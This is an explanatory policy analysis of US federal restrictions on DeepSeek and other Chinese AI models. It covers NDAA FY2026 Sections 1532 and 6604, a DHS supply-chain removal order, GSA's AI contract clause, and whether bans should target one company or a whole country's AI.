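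Blocking DeepSeek's website directly addresses the concern about data going to China, but it does little about how the models behave and doesn't stop a contractor from building a product on DeepSeek's weights. A ban on the weights needs a different justification, because the concern about data mostly disappears when the model runs on American servers.

Nicolas Chaillan, the founder and chief executive of Ask Sage, said thousands of defense staff used DeepSeek through his platform with no direct connection to China, The Star reported. He was selling the platform, so he had a commercial interest in presenting this access as popular and safe. There is no public confirmation of his number. It is plausible that the platform avoided a direct connection to China, since any company with suitable servers can run DeepSeek's R1 model.

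The defense law of December 2025 bars DeepSeek's AI from the department's systems, so Ask Sage presumably had to withdraw it from defense users by some point in 2026. It is not publicly known when Ask Sage ended that access, or whether it did so before the law required it.

### Whether anyone took defense data

DeepSeek received whatever Pentagon staff typed into its chatbot in January 2025, but there is no public evidence that this text was sensitive or that Chinese officials obtained it. There is also no public evidence that DeepSeek took anything staff had not entered or uploaded, apart from the technical details its service collects. A web page cannot normally read other files on a computer.

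In his order, Mullin encouraged civilian agencies to monitor their traffic and flag unusual activity until they had removed DeepSeek. Johnson interprets this as protection in case the tool had compromised their networks. The precaution is sensible, but it is not a report of a breach, and the order does not apply to the Pentagon.

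## What do the later bans cover, and should they cover more?

The bans that followed the January 2025 block name only one Chinese AI developer, DeepSeek. Section 1532 of the defense law removes DeepSeek's AI from Pentagon systems and defense contract work, and leaves decisions about other Chinese companies to the Secretary of Defense. A Homeland Security order also covers American products built with DeepSeek's models, but only at civilian agencies. Neither rule by itself stops an agency from running another Chinese developer's model.

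### What Section 1532 requires

The defense law for fiscal year 2026 took effect on 18 December 2025. Section 1532 gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days, until 17 January 2026, to require the "exclusion and removal" of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices. The term covers AI developed by DeepSeek or High Flyer, including successor versions, and AI from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20 percent. The full text is in the AGORA database of AI laws, under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*.

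Contractors had the same deadline to stop using covered AI to perform defense contracts. A contractor's marketing team could still use DeepSeek for unrelated work. Congress was stricter with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2018, barring agencies from contracting with companies that relied on Huawei equipment, even if they used it only for business unconnected to the government.

Other developers fall into a wider class, the "covered artificial intelligence company." A supplier belongs to it if any of these applies:

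- It is on the Commerce Department's Consolidated Screening List or the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.
- It is domiciled in a covered nation, meaning China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.
- It is under a covered nation's unmitigated ownership, control or influence.

For these companies, the law only required the Secretary to "consider issuing" guidance to remove AI that he had determined to be a national security risk, so he could comply by considering it and deciding against it. If he issues such guidance, contractors must also stop using that AI in defense work.

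Several summaries wrongly describe this duty to consider as a ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) presents Section 1532 as prohibiting systems from covered nations, and so does AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. A contractor relying on either could remove a Chinese model that the section allows, or assume that the Pentagon has already ruled on every Chinese developer.

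The Secretary can waive the prohibitions case by case if he determines that a waiver is necessary for one of four purposes:

1. Scientifically valid research, as a 2002 education law defines it.
2. Evaluation, training, testing or other analysis needed for national security.
3. Counterterrorism, counterintelligence or other operational military activities that support national security.
4. Mission-critical functions.

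The Secretary must also take whatever steps he thinks necessary to reduce the risks. The section sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require him to tell Congress. The Pentagon's rule on Huawei and ZTE equipment in nuclear and homeland defense missions is stricter. It limits a waiver to one year and requires the Secretary to certify to Congress that safeguards are in place and that the department is removing the equipment.

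### How the Pentagon has carried it out

The Pentagon is not known to have published a CIO memo, a contract clause or guidance on other Chinese models to implement Section 1532, though it may have issued instructions internally.

The Pentagon's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a July memo that replaced a version issued on 29 June, changes the department's procurement rules on supply chain security. Its cover letter does not list Section 1532 among the orders and policies the memo implements. This is weak evidence that the memo doesn't implement Section 1532, because the letter also leaves out the laws behind the Huawei rule attached to it.

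The ban on contractors applies even without a contract clause, because Congress wrote it directly into the law. But a clause could settle practical questions. Section 1532 does not mention subcontractors, define "use" or specify how thoroughly a contractor must check the software it buys for DeepSeek's models. The Huawei rule, by comparison, requires bidders to declare whether they will supply the banned equipment, and contracting officers can rely on a "no" unless they have reason to doubt it. A bidder who answers "yes" cannot win the contract without a waiver.

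The Secretary of Defense could also issue an exclusion and removal order. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets him issue orders for defense systems, the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence systems, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The Director of National Intelligence issued the first order, against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company. The Pentagon is not known to have issued one against DeepSeek. An order would add little to the statutory ban on DeepSeek, but the Secretary could use one against a developer that Section 1532 does not name.

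Congress can also revise the section in later defense laws. The fiscal 2027 bill was unfinished in early December 2026, and it is unclear whether the final version will change the rules on Chinese AI.

### The intelligence agencies

Section 6604 of the same defense law is narrower. It gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days, until 16 February 2026, to write standards requiring the removal of "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service." The standards apply to national security systems run by intelligence agencies or on their behalf, as AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* sets out. They must include exceptions for national security and research, with measures to limit the risk.

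The wording closely follows the 2022 law that removed TikTok from federal devices. It suits DeepSeek less well than TikTok, which people use through an app or website, because people can also run DeepSeek's model weights without the company's app. *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, a Senate bill listed by Congress Docket, would apply much the same approach across the executive branch.

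### The Homeland Security order

Mullin's order has a different origin. In 2017, the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to stop using antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. Congress then passed the 2018 supply chain act, which created a council of agencies to investigate suppliers and recommend bans.

On the council's recommendation, Mullin barred civilian agencies from buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and ordered them to remove those companies' products immediately. They must also remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations." Bot Mutiny reports that the order does not cover the agencies' national security systems. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that it also does not stop private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek.

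Where the standard clause applies, such orders bar a government contractor from supplying or using a banned source's products in performing the contract. The contractor must also check SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders while the contract runs, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins Acronis Order and What It Means for Federal Contractors*.

Press accounts disagree about the order's date. Johnson gives 26 June 2026, but according to Bot Mutiny, the order printed in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, lists 24 July as its original release date. EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) reports the same date on the cover, and *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) also describes a July order. The June date may refer to an earlier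 step, such as Mullin's signature.

The order, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, requires agencies to request an exception "within 60 days of the issuance of this order." Johnson instead wrote that they must request one 60 days in advance. The notice does not explain how to count the 60 days, but counting from 24 July, the deadline was 22 September, four weeks before the government published the order on 20 October. An agency must give a "compelling justification," such as harm to a mission-critical function, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, approves or refuses the request.

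None of the three rules seems to cover classified systems at civilian agencies outside the intelligence community, such as those that handle diplomatic cables. These systems normally have no internet connection, so staff could not open DeepSeek's website on them, but an agency could still install a model built on DeepSeek's weights.

### Three test cases

The table applies each rule to the systems it governs, assuming that no waiver or exception applies.

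| Rule | DeepSeek's own app | American product built on DeepSeek's weights | Self-hosted Alibaba Qwen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 (Pentagon) | Barred | Probably barred | Not barred unless the Secretary issues guidance |
| Section 6604 (intelligence agencies) | Barred | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Homeland Security order (civilian agencies) | Barred | Barred | Not covered |

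The later bans clearly cover DeepSeek's app, but whether each one applies depends on where someone uses it. Section 1532 covers the Pentagon's devices and contractors' defense work, so it does not stop a soldier from using the app on a personal phone while off duty.

It is harder to tell whether the bans cover the American product, R1 1776. Perplexity released this version of R1 in February 2025, after retraining it to answer questions on subjects that China censors. Perplexity could argue that it developed R1 1776 itself, which would put the model outside Section 1532. But DeepSeek did most of the training that produced the weights, so a court or contracting officer would probably treat the model as DeepSeek's AI. Section 6604 refers to an application or service, and R1 1776 is neither DeepSeek's app nor an obvious successor to it.

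Mullin's wording clearly covers R1 1776, but its limits are unclear. A program could count as "developed using" DeepSeek if its programmers used the chatbot to write some of the code, even if the finished product contained no DeepSeek model. That reading would be difficult to enforce, and removing such a program would do little for security unless the code was faulty.

Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, shows how much Section 1532 leaves to the Secretary. Alibaba is a covered artificial intelligence company because it is on the list of Chinese military companies that the Department of Defense (2026) published in June. On 5 July, a federal court temporarily suspended one consequence of the listing, a ban on contracting with firms whose lobbyists also work for Alibaba. According to the Pentagon's July memo, contracting officers must still treat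 Alibaba as a Chinese military company for all other purposes. But Section 1532 does not bar Qwen until the Secretary determines that it is a risk and issues guidance. Even without a bar, a team that wanted to run Qwen would need the usual authorization to operate.

Section 1532 treats Alibaba's hosted chatbot the same as a self-hosted copy of Qwen. This is odd, because the chatbot raises much the same concern about sending data to a Chinese company as DeepSeek's app does.

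### Banning one company or a whole country's AI

When a ban names one company, staff and contractors know what to look for, and officials can point to specific findings about that company's service. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood took this approach in February 2025, when they proposed removing DeepSeek from government devices. But users can move to another Chinese service with similar risks, and officials would then have to repeat the process for each new service that became popular, as they did with DeepSeek.

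The No Adversarial AI Act would avoid that problem. The supply chain council would keep a public list of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and agencies could not buy or use anything on it without an exception. Representatives John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House select committee on China, introduced the bill in June 2025, and Senators Rick Scott and Gary Peters introduced a Senate version. By February 2025, lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas had already proposed keeping other Chinese models besides DeepSeek off state devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

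The argument for banning a whole country's AI is convincing for hosted services. The Chinese laws that apply to DeepSeek apply equally to Alibaba and any other company that stores prompts in China, so it makes little sense to bar only one of them from government work. The argument is weaker for self-hosted models. Testers can measure each model's political slant and resistance to attack, so the best reason to reject one for its origin is that it may have hidden behavior that tests miss.

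US officials have also accused Chinese developers of copying American models. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI said that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted "billions of tokens" (small units of text) from American models since at least late 2024 and used them to train their own models, a technique known as distillation. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this. Johnson adds that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba have faced similar accusations.

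If the accusations are true, they are a reason to penalize the companies or to protect American models better. They do not show that a copied model is dangerous to use, and they offer little reason to single out DeepSeek when five other companies are accused of the same thing. Bot Mutiny notes that Mullin's order does not cite the accusations.

### Requiring American AI

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government's shared contracts, has tried to add terms on AI's country of origin to its purchasing rules. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) describes the first draft, from March. In August, Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a later draft because it might exclude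 open-source AI.

The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It covers AI that the government buys, and generally leaves out tools that contractors use only internally. It still includes requirements on a model's origin, ownership and foreign control. Contractors do not have to pass these requirements on to subcontractors for "fully open" models, which have public code and training data as well as public weights, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). This exemption does not cover "open-weight" models, whose training code and data are not public, as Will notes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's main Qwen models are open-weight.

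This distinction makes some sense, because outsiders can examine how a fully open model was made. But they may still miss problems in the training data, and few leading models are fully open.

A model's origin is also hard to define. When DeepSeek released R1, it published smaller models that it had made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's answers. The Llama versions are American models with further training by a Chinese company, so it is not obvious whether a rule based only on whether a model is American would count them as American.

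### Judging tools by their security

Nvidia's head of external affairs, Bruce Andrews, proposed a different principle to GSA: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." Nvidia sells chips to companies that build and run open models, so it benefits when those models are widely available. The principle is still useful because it distinguishes hosted services from self-hosted models.

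The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also argued to lawmakers in December 2026 that open-weight models lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Lower costs matter less on sensitive military systems, for which American open-weight models are also available.

Section 1533 of the defense law, the provision after the DeepSeek ban, already requires a Pentagon team to develop department-wide standards for AI performance, testing and security, according to the Congressional Research Service. The team could apply the same tests to DeepSeek, Qwen and American models. A ban works immediately, though, while testing takes time and has to be repeated when a developer releases a new version.

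A reasonable compromise would be to bar all hosted services that store government prompts in an adversary country, and to judge self-hosted models by test results and the sensitivity of the work. The rules could exclude Chinese weights altogether from intelligence analysis and weapons systems, where a hidden flaw could be disastrous. A tool that sorts public documents on an isolated server needs less protection.

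### The costs of a wider ban

*DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) identifies third-party products as a major problem for tracking DeepSeek. A supplier can rename a model, retrain it or run it on its own servers, where the customer sees only the answers. Kaspersky posed a similar problem because other companies had built its antivirus engine into their products. Agencies can ask suppliers to declare which models they use, but a supplier may not know what its subcontractors have used. A ban on all Chinese model weights would make the search much larger, since developers around the world have built on Qwen.

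Researchers also need access to the models the government is worried about. Sections 1532 and 6604 both allow for research. Mullin's order doesn't list research as a separate ground for an exception, although an agency could argue that testing is in the national interest. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, so it may need CISA's approval to keep DeepSeek's models on its systems for testing. An explicit exemption for isolated test machines would fix this with little risk.

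After the government published Mullin's order, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and of politicizing trade, according to Bot Mutiny. The criticism is weak for DeepSeek's app, since any government has good reason to keep its staff's prompts out of a rival's reach, and China itself blocks ChatGPT. It is stronger against removing an American product that runs on American servers, especially if DeepSeek's only role was helping to write some of the code.
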